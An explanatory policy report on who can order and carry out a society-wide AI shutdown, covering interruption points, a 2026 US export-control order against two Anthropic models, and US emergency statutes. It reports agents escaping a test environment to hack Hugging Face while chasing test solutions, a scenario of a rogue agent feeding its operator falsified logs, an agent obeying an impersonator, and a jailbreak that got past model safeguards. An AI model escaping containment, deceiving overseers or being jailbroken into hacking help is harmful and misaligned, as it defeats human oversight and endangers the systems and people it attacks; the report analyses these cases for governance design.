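# Who may order a society-wide AI shutdown, and how that authority is designed

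## What it means to order an AI shutdown

A shutdown order is a binding instruction to stop AI systems from running, or to stop people from using them. Public authorities have long given similar orders in other fields, such as grounding aircraft and halting dangerous work. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None gave a complete account of how to coordinate a halt, what to preserve during it, or when the system may run again.

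A national AI shutdown would involve equipment that belongs to many companies, although the term politicians and journalists usually use, "kill switch", suggests a single device controlled by one person. Someone would have to give the order, prove that it was genuine and later lift it. No American law written for AI settles who that should be.

### How a model reaches its users

A frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, is essentially a very large set of numbers called weights. Each weight is the strength of a connection in a network, and software adjusts these strengths during training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer is the company that trained the model, and the operator is whoever runs it, which may be a different firm.

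When a person types a question into a chatbot, the request travels over the internet to servers in a data centre. Specialised chips there apply the model's weights to the text and produce an answer, which is called inference. The chips need electricity, cooling and a network connection. Developers often rent this machinery from a cloud company. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, run on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's cloud while Anthropic operates the inference, according to the company's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. Google Cloud also sells access to Claude, and its platform handles failover, the automatic transfer of work to other machines when some break down. Engineers design such services to keep running when parts fail, and a shutdown has to overcome that design.

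AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks through software tools with little supervision, further complicate a shutdown. Perez points out that when a model is told to send an email, it only produces a request, and a conventional program with access to the email account sends the email. That program may run on a different company's servers from the model. Perez counts at least six places where someone could interrupt such a system, and an interruption at each would miss something different.

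| Where the halt falls | What stops | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | New answers and instructions | Instructions already issued |
| The agent's access to a tool | That route into other systems | The agent's program, by retrying or using another tool |
| The server running the agent's program | That copy of the program | The same program on another server; the model, for its other users |
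| The servers running the model | Answers to requests sent there | Agent programs with actions already under way |
| The chips | Computation on those chips | Copies of the model on other chips |
| The electricity supply | Machines at that site, once backup power ends | Everything the agent has already set in motion elsewhere |

None of these halts reverses a payment or restores a deleted record. Developers also lose control of open-weight models when they publish the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall such a model after release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts.

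How difficult a shutdown is depends on where the system runs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a short paper from July 2025, treats shutdown as fairly straightforward if the AI is confined to data centres. Large data centres are hard to hide or move because they need land, cooling and a grid connection, as the forum essay *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* discusses in more detail. But Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, note that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host a runaway system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation quoted in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, says a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" but a global one is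 "an almost impossible thing to do".

### What makes a halt society-wide

In this report, a halt is society-wide if it stops many AI systems at once or a single system on which much of society relies. The criterion is how many people and services depend on what is halted, so an order against one company can qualify if hospitals, banks and government offices all use its model through other firms' products.

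*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) ranks responses on a scale. The lowest class includes automated kill switches and the isolation of particular systems. The middle class includes emergency shutdowns by regulators and the division of national networks. The highest class includes shutdowns across several countries and, against an AI that is actively resisting human control, deliberate cuts to power and production. Society-wide shutdowns begin in the middle class, where Gruetzemacher expects both the incident and the response to impose extreme costs on society.

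Withdrawing one product is usually a smaller matter than a society-wide shutdown. Retiring an old chatbot inconveniences its users, who switch to another. But the boundary between the two is not sharp, and the US government order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models from every customer was close to it.

A pause on training differs from a shutdown because it delays the next model and leaves existing ones running. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Perez observes that such proposals leave open how to stop a system already in operation. The word "off-switch" can blur this difference. In parliamentary testimony published on openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used it for the technical, institutional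 and legal means to restrict AI development, deployment and diffusion, if the political will ever arose. A government could have this standing option to slow the whole field and still be unable to stop a single agent at short notice.

### Authority and capability

Authority is the recognised right to give a shutdown order. Capability is the practical ability to make systems stop, with or without that right.

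A Korean statute shows that the authority to require a shutdown can exist without the ability to carry it out. Under the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, as Perez describes it, the head of any central administrative agency may request an emergency shutdown where there is imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. The agency head cannot stop the service directly, so if the recipient cannot stop it either, the system keeps running despite a valid request.

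Perez cites a documented case in which someone had the capability to shut down an AI agent but not the right to use it. A stranger changed his display name to match that of the agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent did so, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

A more lasting form of the same gap is de facto power, the ability to carry out a shutdown without the legal authority to order one. A cloud company that can disconnect a customer's servers has this power whether or not any statute mentions AI.

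Perez also tried to measure whether technical capacity or legal and institutional authority is usually missing when AI does harm. Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently code some 1,400 incidents from a public database, and retained 1,213. In roughly 80 per cent of these, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element for informational, economic and social harms, such as deepfakes and fraud, was mostly legal or institutional, meaning that somebody could have intervened but nobody had clear authority to. For physical harms and for agents, it was mostly technical capacity. The incidents are reported harms and mostly far smaller than a national emergency, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a society-wide halt would go. The distinction still matters for design, because a new legal power does not help when nobody has the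 technical means to stop the system.

### Six tasks in one halt

An order to halt AI involves at least six tasks: raising the alarm, deciding, authenticating the order, executing it, reviewing it, and allowing a restart. Different people can be responsible for these tasks, as a hypothetical emergency shows.

Suppose a country's hospitals order their medicines through an AI agent. A software firm built the agent on a developer's frontier model and runs it on servers rented from a cloud company. One morning the agent starts cancelling orders and placing others that nobody wants. A hospital pharmacist notices and calls the software firm, whose monitoring shows nothing wrong. The pharmacist then calls the health ministry. The minister, who has the authority to decide under the country's emergency law, orders a nationwide halt. The duty manager at the cloud company receives the order by email.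 Before acting on it, the manager calls the ministry back on a number agreed in advance.

To carry out the shutdown, the cloud company turns off the servers that run the agent's program, the developer blocks the software firm's access to the model, and the drug wholesalers hold the orders already in their systems. Two weeks later, a court examines whether the minister had grounds to stop every hospital's ordering when only one region had reported trouble. The medicines regulator eventually lets the agent back into service, after the software firm has shown what went wrong and how it fixed the problem.

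Giving a single task to a different party changes the outcome. If the software firm had held the decision, the halt would have waited on monitoring that showed no problem. This worry is realistic. In a scenario that Colgan and colleagues constructed, a rogue agent feeds its operator falsified logs for weeks. If the minister had also controlled the restart, the agent might have stayed off for as long as the minister feared being blamed for a second failure.

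Other industries already separate the power to recommend a shutdown from the power to order one. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and to give the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. On an escalator, anyone who sees danger may press the stop button immediately, which is sensible because stopping an escalator is generally safe. Other shutdowns are riskier. Abruptly halting a chemical plant can cause the chemical release that operators are trying to prevent, and halting a hospital's ordering system can harm patients.

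The usual lists of incident-management steps do not make every part of ordering a shutdown explicit. Gruetzemacher names detection, verification, response and recovery, and divides response into containing the system and neutralising the threat. These steps are directed at the machine, and the list has no separate step for deciding on a shutdown or authenticating the order, which concern relations among people. Authentication is easy to overlook, but without it an impostor could give the order. Perez argues that it should work independently of the AI agent, so that the agent can neither judge whether a command binds it nor disable the means of enforcing it.

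People can also decide on a shutdown before an emergency, by setting a threshold that triggers it automatically. For accidental failures, such as many agents interacting faster than people can follow, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that trip automatically, as trading halts do on stock exchanges. OpenAI has adopted a similar procedure internally. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and the responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

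Whoever decides on a shutdown must also choose what to halt. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, say an order has to settle where the incident originates, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to contact them, and how to verify that it worked. In the invented emergency, the minister could have told the developer to switch the model off for everyone. That order would have been simpler to write, but it would have stopped thousands of services that had nothing to do with medicines.

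### The candidates for the decision

Six kinds of decider come up in laws, bills and scholarly proposals:

- A head of government can act quickly and answers to voters, but may know little about the system.
- A regulator or minister can build up expertise and work under a statute that limits the power.
- The developer knows the model best and loses money and customers by halting it.
- An infrastructure company, such as a cloud provider or an electricity utility, can stop machines without the developer's help.
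- An international body could cover systems that run in several countries, if those countries agreed to obey it.
- Several parties could decide jointly, so that no single one could halt AI alone.

The last option comes in degrees. Under sole authority, one person can give the order without anyone's agreement. Under consultation, the decider must hear others but may overrule them. Under concurrence, the order is valid only if another named party agrees. A k-of-n rule generalises this by making the order valid when at least k of n named parties approve it, for instance three of five.

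### Why the question became urgent in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities with their safeguards deliberately reduced. According to OpenAI, all the evidence suggested that the models were seeking the solutions to the test. Later investigations, which Perez summarises, estimated that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test joined the attack.

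Hugging Face detected the intrusion, decided to stop it and did so on its own machines, without knowing where it came from. No public authority ordered the stop. OpenAI, which could have halted the models at their source, traced the intrusion to its own agents only four days later. It has since estimated, with hindsight, that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

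Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran reacted within two days, proposing the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a dangerous model. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the secretary would first consult the director of national intelligence and the Commerce secretary. Foreign governments were worried about a different "kill switch", one on US technology, and in the same week Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to push back on such talk. It had followed White House restrictions on new models, including the June order against Anthropic.

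## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order that led the company to switch off its two newest models for all customers worldwide. No government had taken frontier models offline before. The order was much narrower than a national shutdown, covering two products of one company, but it still required all six tasks of a halt. Most were completed within about a day, under a law that Congress had written for other purposes.

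### From a test report to a shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers screened its users' requests and blocked those that looked like hacking. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

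Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told the company.

The finding reached the government more haphazardly. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about an unrelated subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) gives a slightly different version from a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback.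 Either way, the warning went to Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing (Axios, *Inside the White House's AI power center*, 2026). At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

On Friday morning Bessent met White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others to decide on a response. They first tried to get Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with officials and argued that the bypass was too specific to be dangerous. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. The models were still running after the deadline passed.

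After the informal request failed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a binding order that threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick's order required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Its wording did not require a worldwide shutdown, and American citizens could lawfully have kept using Fable 5. But the requirement took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. People open accounts with an email address, and the R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order, says that anyone can disguise their location with a commercial VPN. The company therefore disabled both models for everyone,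 as it announced that evening in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

This was apparently what the administration wanted. A US official told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, concludes that the order distinguished Americans from foreigners because the only legal tool immediately available did so. On this reading, if Anthropic had checked its customers' passports, the same letter would have left Fable 5 running for most Americans.

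The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, once Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. Public access to Fable 5 resumed the next day.

### How export law became a shutdown power

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict the export of goods, software and technology that matter to national security. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the act through regulations. A company needs a licence to send a controlled item abroad.

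Two features of this system made it usable against an AI model at a few hours' notice. One is the is-informed letter, which lets the bureau impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public rulemaking. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The other is the deemed-export rule, under which a company that shares controlled technology with a foreigner on American soil has legally exported it to the country the foreigner comes from. The rule covers, for example, an engineer in San Francisco who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident.

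The legal grounds became public on 16 June, when Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds. The first is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert said in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that the department had never used this power before. The second is a regulation for items that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

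The main dispute is whether using a model over the internet is an export. The user types a question and receives an answer, and the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau itself said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. It also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

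The department could reply that access to a model eventually gives away the technology through distillation, in which somebody sends the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard essay argues that this reply is unlikely to succeed, because the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein avoids this problem with a theory that some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, might themselves be controlled technology. This could justify restrictions on particular outputs, but Lutnick had applied the licence requirement to the models as a whole.

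Another difficulty with the second ground is that the rule on military intelligence concerns a defined set of countries, while the letter covered every foreign person in the world, including a British hospital's security team. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

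Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, before the text of the letter was public. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground". The objections on remote access seem to be the stronger argument, since they rest on the bureau's own earlier statements. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of frontier models and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing.

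### The Legion suit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion, based in San Jose, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion's product depended on Anthropic's models and that some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that it could not regain ground lost to competitors during a suspension. It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

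Legion's central claim was that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes two of its supporting arguments. The first concerned the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which underlies many US sanctions but does not allow the president to restrict "informational materials". Lutnick had not relied on that act, so Legion was arguing against a possible fallback. The second was based on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court had applied this doctrine in February when it struck down the administration's emergency tariffs, and Legion argued that regulating AI required the same authorisation.

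No judge ruled on these arguments. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can cut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

The outcome shows a weakness of court review as a check on emergency shutdowns. An order that lasts 18 days can easily end before a court rules on it, and the customer who sued then has little reason to keep paying lawyers. The Commerce Department could send another company the same kind of letter, and its lawfulness would be just as uncertain.

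### How dangerous the jailbreak was

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's account on 13 June. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had broken the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, which resulted in "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused.

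Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. When it later tested other models on the same material, three less capable ones (its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small and older models, could produce the demonstration of how to exploit the single flaw.

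Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, so the results call for some caution. But it named the models, most of which other people can use, and outside opinion mostly supported it. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company's position. Christakis cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved came to see the document that prompted the alarm as misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities.

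The tests show that what Amazon's researchers obtained was commonplace, but they do not address the government's worry about what a determined attacker could have obtained by developing the same technique. Anthropic itself described the model behind the guardrails as exceptionally good at hacking. It replied that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, in thousands of hours of testing before the launch. A US official told Axios that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency judged Anthropic's initial changes inadequate. Anthropic reports, however, that the center's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

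The jailbreak may have been only part of the reason for the order. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would deploy the models. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that officials suspected a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos (*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had never raised this with the company (Fortune, 2026). According to a *Washington Post* account that Herrera and Nolan summarise, Anthropic had damaged officials' trust by adding about 50 organisations to an approved list of Mythos recipients, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before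 Fable 5 came out.

If that account is right, Anthropic spent Friday afternoon rebutting a technical report while the officials on the call also had another concern, which they had not described to the company. A developer cannot fix a problem it hasn't been told about, and a rule requiring written reasons would have forced the government to state all its concerns.

### The allegation of retaliation

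Many observers suspected that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. In February, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation no US company had received before. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated publicly after the June letter. The government imposed no such controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and the R Street Institute argued that selective use against "a disfavored firm" discredits export controls.

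On 27 August, District Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon's earlier action against Anthropic was meant to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance", according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026). The ruling makes it more believable that the June order was retaliation, but it concerned other officials acting under other laws. A divided appeals court sided with the Pentagon's national security reasoning in a parallel case under a different statute, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

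Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and several facts support his denial. Amazon, which raised the alarm, stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. Bessent, who received the warning, had been working with Wiles to repair relations with Anthropic. Officials asked for a voluntary withdrawal before they used the law. An administration official said they focused on Anthropic because no other model reached the level of Mythos. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was on hold at the start of July while OpenAI discussed its release with the government. Christakis adds that European authorities would also have come under pressure to act if they had received a credible warning of this kind.

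Lutnick's later comments are consistent with either explanation. In an interview for Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), he said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." He could have meant the safeguards or the company's attitude.

Officials probably issued the order both because they believed the danger was real and because months of hostility had made them less willing to accept Anthropic's assurances. The software developer and blogger Reece (2026) made a similar guess at the time, writing that mutual mistrust surely influenced such decisions. Nobody outside the government can be certain, because it published neither the criteria it applied nor the findings it relied on. Publishing them would also have helped the government if it was acting in good faith.

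### Who decided and who checked

Lutnick signed the letter, and Axios reports that he acted at Trump's direction. The law did not require anyone else to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. S&P Global (2026) reports from the hearing that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications, do not have to formally approve an is-informed letter. Officials from several agencies were consulted in the Friday meetings and calls, but their agencies gave no formal approval.

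The evidence first came from Amazon, which was Anthropic's investor and supplier and, according to Rasser, also its competitor. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had run Amazon's findings past the National Security Agency. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, which he said was done at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, outside his bureau. A US official also told Axios that the government did its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention. None of these statements establishes how much testing was complete when the letter went out, about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. Rasser objects that the government acted without independent validation and left no public written record.

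Anthropic could easily confirm that the order was genuine because Amodei had been on the phone with the same officials that afternoon and could call Lutnick back. Carrying it out was also easy because Anthropic served the models itself, knew how to turn them off and chose to obey.

Review came only after the order and had little effect. On 18 June, six days into the shutdown, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether the department had followed the notice procedure in the 2018 act, and whether it had judged other models by the same standard. They also asked who in the administration would decide whether to restore access.

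The order stopped only a small part of the AI in use. Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors stayed online. A user who lost Fable 5 on Friday night could open GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 instead and, if Anthropic's tests are right, find the same vulnerabilities that had alarmed the White House.

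## Emergency powers governments already hold

Besides export law, a US president who wanted a wider halt to AI could try to use several other old statutes, most of which Congress wrote for wars, shortages and foreign threats. The European Union has a power written for AI models, while China relies mainly on general rules for networks and emergencies.

The falsified-logs scenario from Colgan and colleagues is a good test of the American statutes because it falls well short of a national catastrophe. A mid-sized firm adapts a licensed frontier model for commercial hacking and runs it in rented data-centre space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. The model's developer has no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. Suppose the firm and the data centre are both American, and neither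 will stop the agent voluntarily.

### The American statutes

Four laws are relevant: the Communications Act (section 706), the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the Defense Production Act, and the Federal Power Act, which contains two emergency powers over electricity.

| Power | Who may use it | What it reaches | Who must agree | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 706, radio | President, after proclaiming a war, disaster or other national emergency | Radio stations and some other transmitters | Nobody | No set date |
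| Section 706, wire | President, after proclaiming a war or threat of war | Facilities for wire communication | Nobody | Six months after the war or threat ends, or earlier if Congress so resolves |
| IEEPA | President, after declaring an emergency over a largely foreign threat | Property and transactions with a foreign interest | Nobody, but the president must consult Congress where possible | With the emergency, which the president can renew every year |
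| Defense Production Act, Title I | President | Contracts, materials, services and facilities | Nobody | No set date, but the act itself needs periodic renewal |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Energy secretary | Generation, connection and delivery of electricity | Nobody | On the date in the order, which the secretary can renew |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | Energy secretary | Owners, users and operators of critical grid equipment | President, who must first identify an emergency in writing | After 15 days, unless both act again |

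Almost all of these powers are sole authority. Section 215A involves two office-holders, but a president can dismiss an energy secretary who refuses to act, so the secretary is a weak check.

**Communications networks.** JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes section 706 as giving the president sweeping powers in wartime or a national emergency. However, under the section's text in the U.S. Code (*Title 47—Telecommunications § 606*), the president may close radio stations, which could plausibly include mobile-phone masts, in any national emergency, but may close wire facilities only during a war or the threat of one. Data centres reach the internet mainly through cables, so the stricter rule would normally apply to them. Congress added the wire provision in January 1942, seven weeks after Pearl Harbor, with telephone and telegraph lines in mind.

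The president would therefore have to proclaim a threat of war before using section 706 to disconnect the agent in the test scenario. The radio power would be available, but it would cut off people with phones and leave the agent online. In an actual war, the president could probably order a data centre's network connection closed. Whether the computers that run a model are themselves a "facility or station for wire communication" is untested.

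The section's checks and penalties are also old. Congress can end a wire closure early by a concurrent resolution, which needs no presidential signature, but the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha* makes such resolutions legally doubtful. A company that wilfully disobeys can be fined at most $5,000, though a responsible individual can go to prison for a year, or for up to 20 years if the aim was to injure the United States.

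**Foreign threats.** IEEPA allows broader action. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* lets the president block or prohibit the use of any property in which a foreign country or national has "any interest". An AI service that a foreign company runs for American customers fits this description fairly well. The test scenario does not qualify, because the threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The firm's foreign customers or shareholders might satisfy the "any interest" requirement, but they would not make the threat foreign.

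The act also excludes personal communications that transfer nothing of value and the informational materials that Legion's lawyers pointed to in June. Nobody knows whether a court would put a chatbot's answers in either category.

An order under IEEPA could last for years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, emergencies under the act often continue for nearly a decade, and Congress did not try to terminate one until 2023. A president must declare a new emergency for each new threat, so an existing sanctions programme would not cover a rogue AI.

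**Defence production.** The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, is best known for moving government orders to the front of a supplier's queue, which would not stop a service. A second power allows the president to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence on whatever conditions the president considers necessary. In principle, a president could allocate all of a data centre's capacity to government work and leave none for the agent. A court might find that the government was using allocation as a pretext for shutting down a service.

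There is little precedent for either side. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, notes that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, and that the major questions doctrine would count against extending it to new uses. He was writing about the opposite of a shutdown order, the Pentagon's threat to use the act to make Anthropic supply its model without restrictions, but his account of how a company would respond also applies to a shutdown. The company would probably comply under protest, because disobedience is a crime, and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can take days. When he wrote, Congress had extended the act only through September 2026.

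**Electricity.** Section 202(c) of the US Federal Power Act allows the energy secretary to order temporary changes in how companies generate, connect and deliver power during a shortage or other emergency. Hoplamazian's *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders* reports that the Energy Department had six times since May 2026 authorised two large grid operators to make data centres and other big users switch to their own backup generators. One of the operators, PJM, warned such users in early July to be ready to switch within 15 minutes, but neither operator had used the authority by the time of the article.

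Those orders were meant to prevent blackouts, and a data centre on backup power keeps computing. Refusing electricity to one customer because of what its machines are doing would be a new use of a power that Congress designed to get electricity to people. Duration would not be an obstacle, since the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* found that some orders lasted a few hours, while successive orders covered other emergencies for more than a year.

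Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, comes closer to a modern emergency power. The U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation § 824o–1* defines a grid security emergency as a cyberattack, electromagnetic event or physical attack that seriously affects the reliability of critical electrical equipment, or the imminent danger of one. The secretary may then act without notice or a hearing. If the agent in the test scenario attacked the grid through its access to utilities, the secretary could plausibly order the data centre, as a user of that grid, to disconnect. There might be a dispute over whether software can commit a "malicious act". If the agent attacked only hospitals, section 215A would not apply.

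This section has better safeguards than the older statutes. Every order expires after 15 days unless the president confirms in writing that the emergency or the need for the measure continues. The president must also promptly tell Congress the reasons for declaring an emergency. Companies that break other rules under the act by obeying an order are protected unless they were grossly negligent. A legislature designing an AI shutdown power could copy all of these safeguards.

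### A working protocol: Standard Operating Procedure 303

None of these statutes specifies how an official's order would reach an engineer. The closest American model is Standard Operating Procedure 303, a federal protocol for shutting down mobile-phone networks.

After the July 2005 bombings on London's transport system, US authorities cut mobile service in four New York tunnels, fearing attacks there too. They warned neither the phone companies nor the public. *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*, a summary by the president's telecommunications advisory committee (NSTAC), says the decision "created disorder for both Government and the private sector" when people most needed their phones. The committee recommended a simple process through which the government would give a single, consistent message, and federal officials approved the resulting procedure in March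 2006.

It divides the work as follows:

- A state's homeland security adviser, the adviser's designee or the Department of Homeland Security's operations centre decides on the shutdown.
- The National Coordinating Center, a federal office that works with telecommunications companies, authenticates the decision and asks the requester a set of questions about whether the shutdown is necessary.
- The center notifies the phone companies in the area, which turn off their own networks.
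- Once the center determines that the shutdown is no longer needed, it starts a similar process to restore service.

The procedure can cover a single tunnel or a whole metropolitan area. Its main advantage is that a phone company needs to recognise only one caller, even though officials in any state may make the decision. The questions also make the requester give reasons to someone outside the immediate crisis. NSTAC's summary leaves unclear whether the center can refuse a request after hearing the answers. If it can, the procedure requires the center's concurrence; otherwise, it requires only consultation.

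A process for shutting down AI would be harder to run than one for shutting down mobile service. Only a few companies provide mobile service in any given tunnel, and the government knows who they are. But the agent in the test scenario runs on rented machines under a customer's account, so officials might not know whom to call.

The procedure's secrecy led to a lawsuit. In August 2011, officials of BART, the San Francisco area's transit system, cut mobile service in four stations for three hours to disrupt a protest over a police shooting. It is unclear whether they used the federal procedure, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, asked the Department of Homeland Security for a copy. The department first replied that it could not find the document. After EPIC sued in February 2013, the department found the procedure and released it with large parts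 removed.

The government argued in its *Motion for Summary Judgment* (2013) that publication would reveal a technique for preventing the remote detonation of bombs. A district judge ordered disclosure that November, partly because the department had not identified precisely whose safety was at risk. The appeals court reversed the order in 2015, holding that the department did not have to name particular people who would be in danger, according to Justia's *Electronic Privacy Info. v. DHS* (2015). EPIC received a somewhat fuller version that July, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016.

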